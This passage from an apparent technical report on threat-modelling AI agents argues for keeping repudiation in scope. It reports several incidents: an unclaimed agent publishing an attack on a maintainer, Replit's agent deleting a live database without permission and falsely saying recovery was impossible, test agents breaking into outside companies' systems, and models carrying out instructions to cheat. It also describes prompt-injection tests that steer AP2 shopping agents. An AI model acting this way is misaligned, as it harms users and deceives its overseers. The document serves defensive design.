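The third outcome is the easiest to abuse, since a team can assign a problem to a document that doesn't exist or whose owner doesn't know about the problem. The OPC Foundation's standard is an example of reasonable assignment. It leaves password guessing and social engineering to each industrial site's security management system. If a site uses a separate service to verify users, the standard puts the security of that identity check out of scope and calls it essential that the site's system cover the service. A site operator who reads this knows what is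 missing and who has to supply it. A team writing an agent's threat model can also get the other document's owner to confirm that the gap is covered.

By this test, the exclusion in the OpenClaw audit needed only a small change. Zhang and colleagues could have written that they did not check whether OpenClaw records its tool calls, and named the test or review that should check this. A developer who used their five categories as a checklist would know that passing it does not show whether a dispute about an agent's actions could be settled.

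### Putting a price on the decision

The third question requires an estimate of the losses. Suppose an operator's shopping agent carries out 20,000 actions a month. Users dispute 0.1% of them, with an average of £300 at stake, and in 60% of disputes nobody can prove who is right. All of these figures are invented, but an operator could replace them with its own:

```
20,000 actions × 0.1% disputed   = 20 disputes
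20 disputes × 60% unprovable     = 12 disputes
12 disputes × £300               = £3,600 a month
```

The cost of missing evidence is less than the full £3,600 a month. Suppose that half of the 12 unprovable denials are true, and that the operator ought to pay for those. The wrong party then bears £1,800 a month, whether the operator refunds all 12 or refuses them all. If it refunds them all, it pays £1,800 for false denials, and if it refuses them all, honest users lose the £1,800 they were owed.

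Now suppose that a better record would cost £1,000 a month and settle 10 of the 12 disputes, five in favour of the users and five in favour of the operator:

| | Operator refunds unprovable denials | Operator refuses them |
|---|---|---|
| Change in refunds | £1,500 less | £1,500 more |
| Cost of the record | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| Operator's net result | Gains £500 | Loses £2,500 |
| Users' net result | Dishonest users lose £1,500 | Honest users gain £1,500 |

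An operator that refunds unprovable denials has a modest financial reason to put repudiation in scope. One that refuses to refund them would be £2,500 a month better off without the evidence, and could justify leaving repudiation out on its own finances alone. Under that policy, however, users bear the risk, and the operator would need their agreement to accept it. Anyone who reviews a threat model should therefore ask about the refund policy before accepting a calculation that shows the risk to be small.

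The estimate is sensitive to the dispute rate, and would be £18,000 a month if that rate rose from 0.1% to 0.5%. This could happen if dishonest customers learned that the operator refunds everyone whose denial it can't disprove. An operator that accepts the risk should therefore set a dispute rate at which it will reconsider.

An average can also hide the disputes that matter most. One disputed order like the one for gloves, with £16,560 at stake, would equal more than four and a half months of ordinary losses. The operator could reasonably accept the risk for orders under £50 and still require full evidence for every order over £5,000.

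## Checking which failures go unseen when it is left out

An estimate of losses can only include the disputes that a team expects. A broader objection to excluding repudiation is that it hides accountability failures the team would otherwise have found. One way to test this is to classify past incidents using only the other five STRIDE categories and see which findings disappear. The result doesn't depend on what the companies' own threat models contained.

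| Incident | Categories that apply | What a team would examine |
|---|---|---|
| An agent publishes an attack on a software maintainer (February 2026) | Tampering, perhaps | Whether the agent can rewrite its own instructions |
| A coding agent deletes a customer's live database (July 2025) | Tampering, denial of service, elevation of privilege | Permissions, backups, access to live data |
| An agent shops or writes code under its user's name | Spoofing, perhaps | How the agent identifies itself |
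| OpenAI's agents get into Hugging Face's systems (July 2026) | Spoofing, information disclosure, elevation of privilege | Isolation of the test, credentials, stored data |
| Anthropic's agents get into three organisations' systems (disclosed July 2026) | Information disclosure, elevation of privilege | Isolation of the test, credentials, stored data |

Anyone who knows how an incident ended can stretch a category to cover it, for example by counting almost any missing record as tampering. The table counts an incident as tampering only if someone changed data without permission.

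### An agent that nobody claimed

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, rejected a code change from crabby-rathbun, an account that appeared to belong to an OpenClaw agent. According to Willison (2026), the account responded with a link to its own blog post attacking Shambaugh. Nobody came forward as its operator. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh complained of "zero traceability" to whoever was behind such an agent.

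A team working through the other five categories would have found little wrong. The agent used its own account, and its operator had told it to blog frequently, so it had permission to publish. Checking for tampering might have led the team to the agent's "soul" document, a text file that describes an OpenClaw agent's personality and that the agent can edit. But none of the five categories would have prompted the team to ask how a stranger harmed by the agent could find its operator.

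Public records helped only a little. Shambaugh collected the account's activity on GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code, and found that the agent had worked for 59 hours without a break and published the attack eight hours in. He considered this good evidence that it was acting autonomously, but it doesn't rule out a person sending the agent a message during those hours. He also asked anyone who said the agent was theirs to send him a unique key and post the same key on one of its accounts. That would prove control of the account, but not what the person had told the agent before the attack.

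The operator later came forward anonymously and denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up. This made a case of untraceability also one of repudiation. The denial was hard to interpret because one line says "I did tell it what to say", presumably with a "not" missing. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an agent. He had no activity logs beyond GitHub's to narrow this down.

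The operator's messages to the agent and the edit history of the soul document could have narrowed down the cause of the attack considerably. The operator published a version of the document that included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", but didn't know when either line was added. If the operator wrote them, the attack looks like the result of a careless setup, whereas if the agent added them, the operator's fault is closer to a failure to supervise. The operator had also switched between models from several providers, so no single provider had a complete record.

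Shambaugh thinks the exact explanation matters less than people think, because either way, personal attacks have become easy to produce and hard to trace. He is right about the danger to the public, but the explanation still matters for deciding what this operator owes him, for instance under the liability proposal in *Acting with AI*.

A threat model without repudiation would therefore miss an important finding here, but it's less clear that including repudiation would have helped. The operator described the project as a kind of social experiment and had little reason to collect evidence for a future victim. The finding would have been more useful to OpenClaw's developers, who could make the software keep old versions of the soul document by default, or to GitHub, which held the best surviving evidence. Shambaugh had to ask GitHub not to delete the account.

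### Actions under the user's own name

Public disputes about code that an agent committed under a developer's name are harder to find, but people certainly do pass off such code as their own. PC Gamer reports that matplotlib's volunteers receive AI-written code that people have copied and pasted, as well as changes that agents submit themselves.

Suppose a developer lets an agent use her account, it adds a faulty line of code, and she says, "I didn't write that." That's true, but the project's history lists her as the author. This isn't spoofing, because she lent the agent her account, or tampering, because she had permission to change the code. The five categories other than repudiation would not cover whether she had read the line before it was added.

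For many projects, not knowing whether a person or an agent wrote a line is a small loss, because the project can hold whoever submits the code responsible for it. The loss is larger if the project wants to know which other changes came from the same agent, because the submitter's name is also on the code she wrote herself.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, didn't identify itself as an agent. Perplexity has argued that an assistant fetching content for a user works just like a human assistant. A team could classify Amazon's complaint as spoofing, and might fix it by having the agent identify itself. Amazon would then know that an agent placed an order, but if the customer later said she had wanted something else, Amazon still wouldn't know what she had asked for.

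Comet is not the only agent that is hard to recognise. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 widely used agents, as they stood at the end of 2025:

| Practice | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented default of disclosing that they are AI | 21 |
| Publishes stable identifiers and network addresses that websites can check | 7 |
| Identifies itself in a way that resembles the Chrome browser | 6 |
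| Signs each web request cryptographically | 1 |
| Provides detailed traces of its actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Shows summarised reasoning without detailed traces of tool use | 6 |
| Has no usage monitoring, or only tells users when they reach a limit | 12 |

ChatGPT Agent is the only agent that signs its requests. If its operator denied that the agent had sent a request, the signature would settle the dispute, but it wouldn't identify the user or what she asked the agent to do.

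These figures describe what companies document rather than what their agents do. Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and correspondence, and did not test the agents' behaviour. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 made substantive comments. Some agents may therefore identify themselves or keep records even though their companies haven't said so publicly.

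The logging figures are especially easy to misread. "Usage monitoring" may mean little more than a count of how much of an allowance someone has used, so the 12 agents in the last row could still log every action. A detailed trace on the user's screen is no help in a dispute six months later if nobody saved it. For many of the business agents, Staufer and colleagues couldn't tell from public documents whether customers can monitor individual runs, so a company buying one would have to ask.

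### Incidents in which ordinary records were enough

The Replit case fits the objection less well than its reputation suggests, because nobody with money at stake denied anything. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor. Tom's Hardware reported that the agent, when pressed, admitted running database commands without permission. Lemkin had kept the conversation and published it, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly accepted that the company's agent had deleted the data.

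The agent also exaggerated the damage. Lemkin's posts, reproduced by LatestLY, show that it told him it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, was impossible. It was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data. A more trusting customer might have given up on recovering it.

Fortune (2025) describes three of Replit's fixes: separating development databases from live ones, improving rollbacks, and adding a mode in which the agent can plan but not change the code. A team could have arrived at all three by considering tampering, denial of service and elevation of privilege. None of them stops the agent from giving a false account of what it has done. A team that excluded repudiation might miss this problem, although ordinary testing could also reveal it.

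Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is better evidence that a team can do without the repudiation category. It describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July 2026, and by the next day the company had found three incidents in which its models had gained access to outside organisations' systems. It had the transcripts because it used these tests to measure what its models could do. The transcripts were enough to tie each incident to a particular model, whether or not anyone at Anthropic had thought about repudiation.

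The affected organisations were in a weaker position. The two that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the activity, which dated back to April in the earliest cases. If Anthropic had kept quiet, they might never have known whom to ask, and if it had denied involvement, they might have struggled to prove otherwise. Anthropic was discussing an outside review in which METR, a group that evaluates AI models, would have access to all the transcripts. Such a review can catch a misleading summary, but METR would still be reading records that Anthropic had kept.

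Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, did notice its intruder. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, says the company had recorded more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and reconstructed a timeline from them, but still didn't know which model was behind the agents. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its investigation had found the agents were running on its own models. A victim can thus have a detailed record of an attack and still depend on the other side to learn who did it.

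It is uncertain how much each company's records contributed to the attribution. OpenAI says its security team discovered the anomalous activity internally, but The Record said it was unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without Hugging Face's analysis.

OpenAI's earlier mistake was failing to act on evidence it already had. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the suspicious activity to OpenAI's own agents but decided that the test didn't need to stop. A month earlier, an internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission. A threat model that only required more records of the agents' behaviour would therefore have missed the problem.

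Records of how people handled the June alert may matter to the officials now looking into the incident. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena and that other states asked it to preserve internal documents. Investigators would probably want to know who saw the alert, what information it contained and why those people let the test continue. OpenAI disclosed the alert itself, so nothing suggests a false denial here. But a manager at another company might deny having been told about an alert, and even a perfect log of the agent's actions couldn't refute that. A team that uses the denial table would have to add the people who receive alerts.

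### Whether people cheat more through a machine

The companies in these incidents admitted what their agents had done, so the incidents give little indication of how people behave when they can profit from an agent's dishonesty and plausibly say they never asked for it. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this.

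The first main study had 597 participants. Each participant was to have ten die rolls reported and earned as many US cents as the number reported, from 1 to 6. Honest reports would earn 35 cents on average, while reporting a six every time would earn 60. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three groups left the reporting to a machine but instructed it in different ways:

| How the participant gave instructions | Honest participants |
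|---|---|
| Reported the rolls without a machine | 95% |
| Specified what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of examples to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study, with 801 people, let participants in the machine groups choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were very similar to those in the first study. This makes it less likely that people cheated only because the experiment required them to delegate.

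Köbis and colleagues had predicted more cheating with the training examples and the dial, because both let people get a dishonest result without explicitly asking for it. Someone who turns the dial toward profit can say, "I never told it to lie." The results fit this explanation, but deniability can't account for all the cheating. Honesty also fell by about 20 percentage points among people who had to write an explicit rule for every roll and so had little they could deny. Köbis and colleagues hadn't expected that drop, which suggests that delegating the act makes cheating easier even without a good excuse.

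Most people instruct today's agents in ordinary language, and the results for such instructions were milder. In one study, 390 people wrote instructions for the die-roll task. They classified about a quarter of their own instructions as asking for some cheating, while independent human raters put the share at 40%. People didn't ask for significantly more cheating from machines than from other people. In a later study about declaring income for tax, the difference was small but present. On average, people meant machines to declare 82.9% of the income and human agents to declare 85.0%.

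The machines and the human agents differed much more in how they responded. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Machines carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so these rates may not apply to current agents.

Replacing a human assistant with an agent may therefore remove someone who would have refused the request and could have testified about it. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. That evidence could make up for the missing witness, but only if someone keeps the instructions. In the first study, the position of the dial recorded precisely what each participant had asked for. A company that keeps only its agent's outputs would have the false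 reports but no record of the setting that led to them.

Suppose a sales manager sets an agent to maximise revenue, and the agent tells customers that a product is nearly sold out when the warehouse is full. The manager used her own login, the agent had permission to write to customers, and nobody altered the stock records. A team using the other five categories could easily approve this design. If the team also asked what the manager might deny, it would keep a record of her setting and the warnings she saw when she chose it.

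The experiments support keeping a manager's instructions as evidence, but they don't show that keeping them would make her more honest. None of the four main studies compared people who knew that someone would check their instructions with people who didn't. The stakes were also a few cents, and a manager who could lose her job might behave differently.

### Incidents that nobody traces

Of the five kinds of incident, only the matplotlib case shows a large loss from excluding repudiation. Such losses may be more common than this suggests, because an action that nobody can trace to an agent is unlikely to become known as an agent incident. It may look like a bug or a colleague's mistake, or go unnoticed.

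Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, points out in Gallagher, Manson and Robertson's *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that Anthropic found its models' intrusions because it went looking, and that nobody knows how widespread hacking by autonomous AI is. In Daily Sabah's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 companies during tests*, Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research similarly suspects that other leading AI companies have had incidents they didn't detect or didn't disclose. Neither estimates the number of such incidents, and there may be no good way to do so.

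A made-up example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose agents cause 100 harmful incidents, 50 of them untraceable. If 90% of the traceable incidents become public but only 10% of the untraceable ones do, the public hears of 45 traceable incidents and 5 untraceable ones. Someone who studied only the public cases would conclude that 10% of incidents are untraceable, when the true figure is 50%.

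There is also some bias in the other direction. The matplotlib agent became a story partly because it was unclear who ran it, whereas a customer who gets a refund for a wrongly ordered printer doesn't make the news. Disputes that companies settle quietly are missing from the public record, whether or not the evidence was good.

A team can get better evidence from its own system than from published incidents. It can search old records for unreported harm, as Anthropic did, but that will only find actions that left a record. To find the rest, it has to start with effects, such as a changed file or a delivered parcel, and try to trace each one back to the agent and the person who asked for it.

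## Proving who authorised the agent's action

If the purchasing manager gives the glove agent her password for the supplier's website, the supplier can't tell the agent's orders from her own. Engineers who work on OAuth, a family of standards that lets people give a program limited access to their accounts, call this impersonation. Under OAuth, the program receives a token, a piece of data it presents to show what it may do. In a draft of the OAuth standard on exchanging tokens, Jones writes that a party impersonating someone is "indistinguishable" from that person to anyone who receives the token.

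*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a made-up example. A firm's mail system shows four emails with attachments from an agent's account, but the agent's log lists only three. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. An auditor couldn't tell which of these happened without another record, such as an identifier for the program that sent the email.

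Many organisations probably have this problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cites a 2026 survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. The paper goes too far in concluding that, if the survey is representative, about three-quarters of deployments lack accountability. A company that can trace actions in nine of its ten environments would also fall outside the 28%.

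### From the user's grant to the counterparty's check

The alternative to impersonation is delegation, in which the agent acts under its own identity and shows that the user gave it authority. For the glove agent, the manager could sign a grant like this:

```
Granted by:   purchasing manager, with her own key
Granted to:   glove agent, identified by its own key
May do:       order gloves from two named suppliers
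Limits:       £5,000 per order, until 31 March
Sub-agents:   allowed, with the same or narrower limits
```

Her signature is evidence against a later claim that she never let the agent order gloves. The limits protect her only if the program that checks them can apply them without judgement. It can compare a price with £5,000, but it can't easily decide whether an order is "a sensible quantity".

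The agent signs each order with its own key, so the supplier can distinguish its orders from the manager's. If it asks another agent to compare prices, it gives that agent a narrower grant, perhaps one that only allows reading catalogues. The record of the grant should identify both agents and the grant's limits. No sub-agent should have more authority than the agent that called it.

Before shipping, the supplier checks the signatures, the expiry date and that each grant stays within the previous one. It also has to compare the actual order with the limits. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, stress that neither a known identity nor a delegated power shows that a particular request is authorised. The glove agent may be genuine and have a valid grant, but an £18,400 order still exceeds its authority.

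They also separate evidence of identity, authorisation and execution. In the glove order, the agent's key shows which agent made the request, and the grant shows whether the agent was allowed to make it. Neither shows what happened next. A supplier could approve an order for 40 cases and ship 400 because of a fault in its own software, and only a record of execution would show the error.

In one formal model, evidence of authorisation has to tie together the agent, the exact request, the circumstances and the version of the policy that applied. It must also include a time and a one-time number so that nobody can use the evidence twice. If the evidence left out the agent, another agent could reuse it, and if it left out the request, someone could use permission for one order to justify a different one.

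Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández built a prototype that uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The cleaning company could in principle use one to show that an order was within its limit without telling the supplier the limit. A buyer negotiating prices might value that. But the prototype doesn't yet tie the proof to the circumstances of the request, so it implements only part of the model.

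### Token exchange, Biscuit and HDP

Several existing schemes record delegation. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define how a program asks a server to exchange one token for another, either to impersonate a user or to act as the user's delegate. A delegation token can name both the user and the current actor, with earlier actors nested inside:

```
user:  purchasing manager
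actor: price-comparison agent
       earlier actor: glove agent
```

This fixes the basic problem with shared passwords, but it is weak evidence of the earlier hand-overs. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a write-up sent to the OAuth mailing list, points out that the nested entries are not individually protected. Someone with two genuine tokens could combine entries from both into a chain of delegation that never happened. The server usually signs the token as a whole, so the supplier can confirm who issued it but must trust the issuer about the earlier steps. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, adds that the standards do not represent these actors consistently across token types. Two companies might therefore record the same hand-over differently.

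Biscuit, an open-source token format hosted by the Eclipse Foundation, is better at enforcing limits. Anyone can verify a Biscuit token with public information, and the token includes rules that a program can evaluate. Whoever holds the token can add restrictions without contacting the issuer. The glove agent could add a rule that allows only catalogue searches and pass the restricted token to the price-comparison agent, which couldn't remove the rule.

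However, Biscuit is a bearer token, so anyone who has it can use it, including a thief. According to the documentation for its Haskell version, anyone who has a Biscuit token can also create a more restricted one. A valid token therefore doesn't identify who restricted it or who presented it. Biscuit's developers say it isn't an authentication protocol, so a team that expects denials should combine it with a separate key for each agent.

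The Human Delegation Provenance protocol (HDP) concentrates on recording the chain. As described by Dalugoda (2026), in *HDP*, a token names the person, describes what they authorised and lists every hand-over, or "hop". The signatures build on one another:

```
signature 0 = sign(session, person, authorised scope)
signature 1 = sign(signature 0, hop 1)
signature 2 = sign(signature 0, hop 1 with signature 1, hop 2)
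```

Anyone who has the issuer's public key and the session identifier can check the chain offline. If someone alters hop 1, signatures 1 and 2 both fail. Dalugoda says that removing a hop also breaks the signatures, but this is true only if another hop follows it. Someone who removes hop 2 from the end of the chain still has a valid token that ends at hop 1. A company could hide its agent's part in a task this way, unless someone else had kept the full token.

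HDP's current version, 0.1, also signs every hop with the issuer's key. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* says HDP provides key-holder non-repudiation for each hop, but in this version the key holder is always the issuer. If the software firm issues the tokens, its signature on hop 2 shows only that the firm recorded a hand-over to the price-comparison agent. The agent's owner could still deny that the agent took part. Dalugoda plans to support separate keys in version 0.2.

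HDP relies on other software to enforce the authorised scope. The scope has fields for permitted tools and the number of hops, but none for an amount of money, so the £5,000 limit would have to go in the free-text description of the user's intent. HDP does record exceptions well, because a new token can refer back to the one it replaces. If the manager had approved an order above her limit, the software firm could show a second token with the new limit and a link to the first.

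| Scheme | What a third party can verify | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | A server issued a token that names the user and the agent acting for her | Earlier hand-overs have no signatures of their own |
| Biscuit | The token came from the issuer, and nobody has widened its rights | It doesn't identify who is using it |
| HDP 0.1 | The issuer signed the grant and each hop that remains in the token | The agents don't sign their own hops, and the scheme enforces no spending limit |

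### Why more cryptography can't prove intent

Even with perfect records of every hand-over, these schemes would provide only key-holder non-repudiation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls intent non-repudiation an open problem because a model's probabilistic reasoning, which leaves no cryptographic record, lies between the task a person approves and the action that follows.

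A signature can only authenticate the data that someone signed. When the manager signs a request to "reorder gloves", nobody has chosen a quantity yet. A longer key, a signature at every hop or a blockchain would make those two words harder to forge, but would not show whether she meant 40 cases or 400.

The paper recommends human approval and formal proof instead of more cryptography, but each has limits. It is easy to prove that the order falls within the instruction if the instruction specifies 40 cases and at most £5,000, but impossible if the instruction is "reorder gloves", because there is no quantity to check against. Approval works better for loose instructions, since the manager signs after the agent has filled in the details.

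Zhao points out that neither a confirmation nor a grant shows what the approver understood, so human approval doesn't fully prove intent either. But it greatly narrows the dispute. If the manager had signed a document that contained the quantity, she could no longer say that nobody showed it to her.

### An agent's own note of an approval

The signed approval has to come from a trustworthy source. Zhao imagines a firm whose agent needs a person's approval each time it emails an attachment outside the company. The approval must name the recipient and include a hash of the attachment.

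One email clearly meets this policy. The firm's authorisation server recorded the user's approval at 10:02:11, and the mail system delivered the email four seconds later to the same recipient with the same attachment. For another email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, but the server has no matching approval. Zhao counts this as a violation if the server's log is complete. The user may well have wanted to send the email, but the log entry proves only that the agent's software recorded a confirmation under her account.

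Zhao also proves that an operator's own records aren't enough to show that a person approved an action. The proof compares two histories in which the operator's logs are identical. In the first, a person approved the action, while in the second, nobody did, but the software recorded an approval anyway. Any method that uses only these logs must give the same result in both cases, so it can't reliably establish that someone approved. The same reasoning applies if an independent record shows an approval but omits an important detail such as the quantity.

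In the glove dispute, the software firm's own log therefore can't prove that the manager approved the order. An entry in the cleaning company's login system would be much better evidence if it listed the supplier, the 400 cases and the price, and predated the order.

Zhao's proof assumes that an approval from a signed-in account comes from the account's holder, so it doesn't help if someone stole the manager's login or she lent it to the agent. She must approve with something the agent can't use, such as a fingerprint or a hardware key.

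People who have to approve every action might also click through without reading. Zhao would let one grant cover a defined batch, such as several documents for the same recipient. The manager could similarly approve a month's glove orders at once, with the quantity and supplier specified for each order.

### AP2's signed mandates

AP2 applies many of these ideas to payments. Google published the protocol in 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026, according to *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026). In *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, Google announced that it was transferring the protocol to the alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards. The alliance is now working on specifications based on contributions from Google and Mastercard.

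A mandate is a signed authorisation. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent buys and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers the payment and goes to the credential provider, the company that supplies the user's card or other means of payment. Either mandate can be open, which sets conditions for a future purchase, or closed, which authorises one particular purchase.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes these steps for a user who is present:

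1. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs the final order.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls, shows the purchase to the user and asks for her approval.
3. The trusted surface creates the two signed mandates. Both contain a hash of the merchant's signed order, so nobody can use them for another order.
4. The credential provider checks the Payment Mandate, the merchant checks the Checkout Mandate, and the payment processor checks that the payment belongs to the order.
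5. The merchant and the payment processor return signed receipts.

If the user won't be present, she signs open mandates in advance. They name the agent's public key and can restrict the merchants, products, quantities, price and dates. The agent later signs the closed mandates itself, and the companies that receive them check the purchase against her conditions.

In a dispute, someone can collect the mandates and receipts, recompute the hashes and check that everything matches. The AP2 specification treats the result as evidence of what the user and the other parties saw. The specification doesn't cover how long to keep this evidence, how to retrieve it or how to resolve the dispute.

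A threat modeller should check whose key signs the user's mandates, because AP2 allows two arrangements. The trusted surface can sign with a credential that an issuer outside the agent has given the user. Or the company that provides the agent can sign with its own key after the user approves on its screen. In the glove dispute, that company would be the software firm. Its signature would prove only that the firm said the manager had approved the order, which is the claim she disputes. The glove agent's specification should therefore require mandates to be signed with her own credential.

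AP2's documentation also promises "non-repudiable proof of intent", which is more than mandates can provide. The shopping agent writes the mandates' contents, and the specification doesn't require them to include the user's original request. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes the task more modestly, as establishing what the user authorised, what the agent was allowed to do and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds. Mandates can provide good evidence on all three, but a purchase can stay within those bounds and still not be what the user wanted.

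### Tests of AP2

AP2's designers assume that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so they rely on the user's conditions to limit the damage when planted text misleads an agent. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), an early test of the protocol's first version, found that mandates protect the execution of a transaction but not the reasoning behind it.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested this more thoroughly. In their scenario, the user is honest and a malicious merchant controls the product descriptions that the agent reads. The table shows the results for the Gemini Flash-Lite models that AP2's sample agents use by default:

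| Effect of the merchant's text | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The agent looked up another user's payment details | 90% |
| The basket differed from what the user had seen | 56% |
| The agent chose a more expensive product because of a claim about stock or product lineage | 73.3% |

The last attack is the hardest to deal with in a dispute. The merchant's text gave no instructions, the basket matched the product listing, and the mandates were valid. A user who said "I didn't want that one" would be right, but all the signed evidence would be consistent with the purchase.

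The attack on product choice worked on all 17 Google models in the study, but it worked on a model from another company only 1.2% of the time. Choosing a more resistant model could therefore prevent many of these disputes, although buyers have no easy way to identify one. Louck and colleagues used AP2's sample agent for users who are present, which has no conditions, so the high success rates don't show that AP2's conditions fail.

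They also built a defence that ties each lookup of payment details to the current session and compares the basket with the listing. It blocked the first two attacks without stopping any legitimate purchases. It can't detect the last attack, so it asks the user to confirm any spending she hasn't authorised.

Aviv and colleagues examined version 0.2 and listed 48 threats. Using AIVSS, they rated eight of them high in at least one configuration of the protocol. No complete public deployment existed, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks that covered all eight. They concluded that valid signatures don't ensure that a purchase reflects the user's intent if someone has manipulated the information that led to it. They treat an accurate trusted surface as a separate requirement. If the screen showed 40 cases while the manager's key signed for 400, she could truthfully deny approving 400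 even though the signature was valid.

### The glove order with a signed £5,000 limit

Suppose the cleaning company uses AP2. The manager signs open mandates with her own credential and sets a limit of £5,000 per order. Text planted on a catalogue page then misleads the agent into ordering too many gloves.

If the agent tries to order 400 cases, the credential provider should refuse the £18,400 payment. The supplier might still truthfully say that nobody told it about a limit, because AP2 puts the price range in the Payment Mandate, which the supplier doesn't normally receive. A supplier that ships first and invoices later could therefore send all 400 cases before anyone checks the order against the limit.

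Quantities go in the Checkout Mandate, which the supplier has to check. If the manager had signed for 40 cases, the supplier should reject an order for 400 whatever the payment terms. The company could also define a new condition that puts the £5,000 limit in the Checkout Mandate. It would first have to make sure its suppliers support it, because suppliers following AP2 treat unknown conditions as failed.

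These are the likely results if the manager signs only the price limit:

| Order | What the signed evidence settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 400 cases for £18,400, with no further approval | The agent exceeded its authority | Why it tried to order so many |
| 400 cases for £18,400, with the manager's signature on that order | Her key approved the exception | Whether she noticed the quantity, and whether planted text led the agent to propose it |
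| 108 cases for £4,968 | The order was within the agent's authority | Whether she wanted that many, and whether planted text was responsible |

The order for 108 cases is the most awkward for the manager. The limit reduces the cost of the unwanted gloves from £16,560 to £3,128, but the grant makes that smaller loss harder to dispute because it shows that the agent had permission to spend the money. Her company would probably have to pay, since an agent's mistakes usually count as its user's own. Neither the grant nor the mandates contain the catalogue page that misled the agent.

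A limit on each order doesn't cap the total. If the grant allowed repeated orders, a misled agent could buy 108 cases five times and spend £24,840. AP2 has a budget condition that caps total spending. A monthly budget of £2,000 would cover the 40 cases the manager wanted but not an order for 108.

The manager could reduce the risk further by signing an authorisation for 40 cases of a named product from a named supplier at no more than £46 a case. Planted text could then change little about the order, but she would have to choose the product and supplier herself, which is most of the work the agent was meant to do.

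## Keeping a record of actions that no party can alter unnoticed

A signed authorisation for 40 cases of gloves is evidence of what the manager allowed, but not of what the agent did. For that, the parties need a record of the agent's actions. The software firm normally keeps this record, but the firm has a stake in the dispute and could change or remove entries that damage its case. The manager therefore needs a way to detect if it has done so.

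### What the record has to guarantee

The first four columns of the denial table follow a definition that Keita and Homan give in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*. Its formal version starts with a designation, a rule *D* that selects the actions the record must cover. For the glove agent, *D* might select every order, every approval request and every call to another agent, but leave out catalogue searches. The record then has to meet this condition:

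```
If the agent executes action x_k and D(x_k) = 1,
the record contains an entry e_k that ties together
    α_k          the agent that performed x_k
    (ι_k, ω_k)   the inputs and outputs observed at the time
    k            the position of x_k in the order of the session
```

After the session, nobody may be able to deny or alter any of these without a verifier rejecting the record and locating the altered entry. "Nobody" includes the agent and its operator. Keita and Homan call this property agent non-repudiation and derive three guarantees from it:

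| Guarantee | What nobody can do | Example of a denial it defeats |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Deny that the action occurred or that this agent performed it | "Our agent placed no order." |
| Content | Claim different inputs or outputs | "Our agent ordered 40 cases." |
| Order | Claim that the action occurred at a different point | "She approved it before the order went out." |

The content guarantee covers what the system logged at the time, not what a rerun would produce.

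These guarantees cover only the actions that *D* selects. If the firm's rule selects orders but not approval requests, its record can satisfy the whole definition and still be useless for deciding whether the manager approved 400 cases. A modeller can avoid this by basing *D* on the table of denials. For each denial in scope, *D* should select at least one action whose entry would help confirm or refute it.

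### Recording an action before it takes effect

The definition also requires completeness, since an action that left no entry can't be checked. Keita and Homan say that completeness holds "by construction" when the software has no path by which a selected action can take effect before its entry exists. One way to achieve this is to put a recorder at the tool boundary, where the agent's software hands a request to a tool. The recorder writes the glove order into the record and only then releases it to the supplier. This makes the firm's ordering somewhat less reliable, because no order goes out if the recorder breaks down.

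Telling the agent to log its own actions doesn't meet this standard. Suppose its instructions say, "Write every order to the log before you place it." The model might skip this step on its own or because of text planted on a catalogue page. The ordering tool would still accept the order because it isn't connected to the log. A bug or a dishonest operator could also leave an order unlogged.

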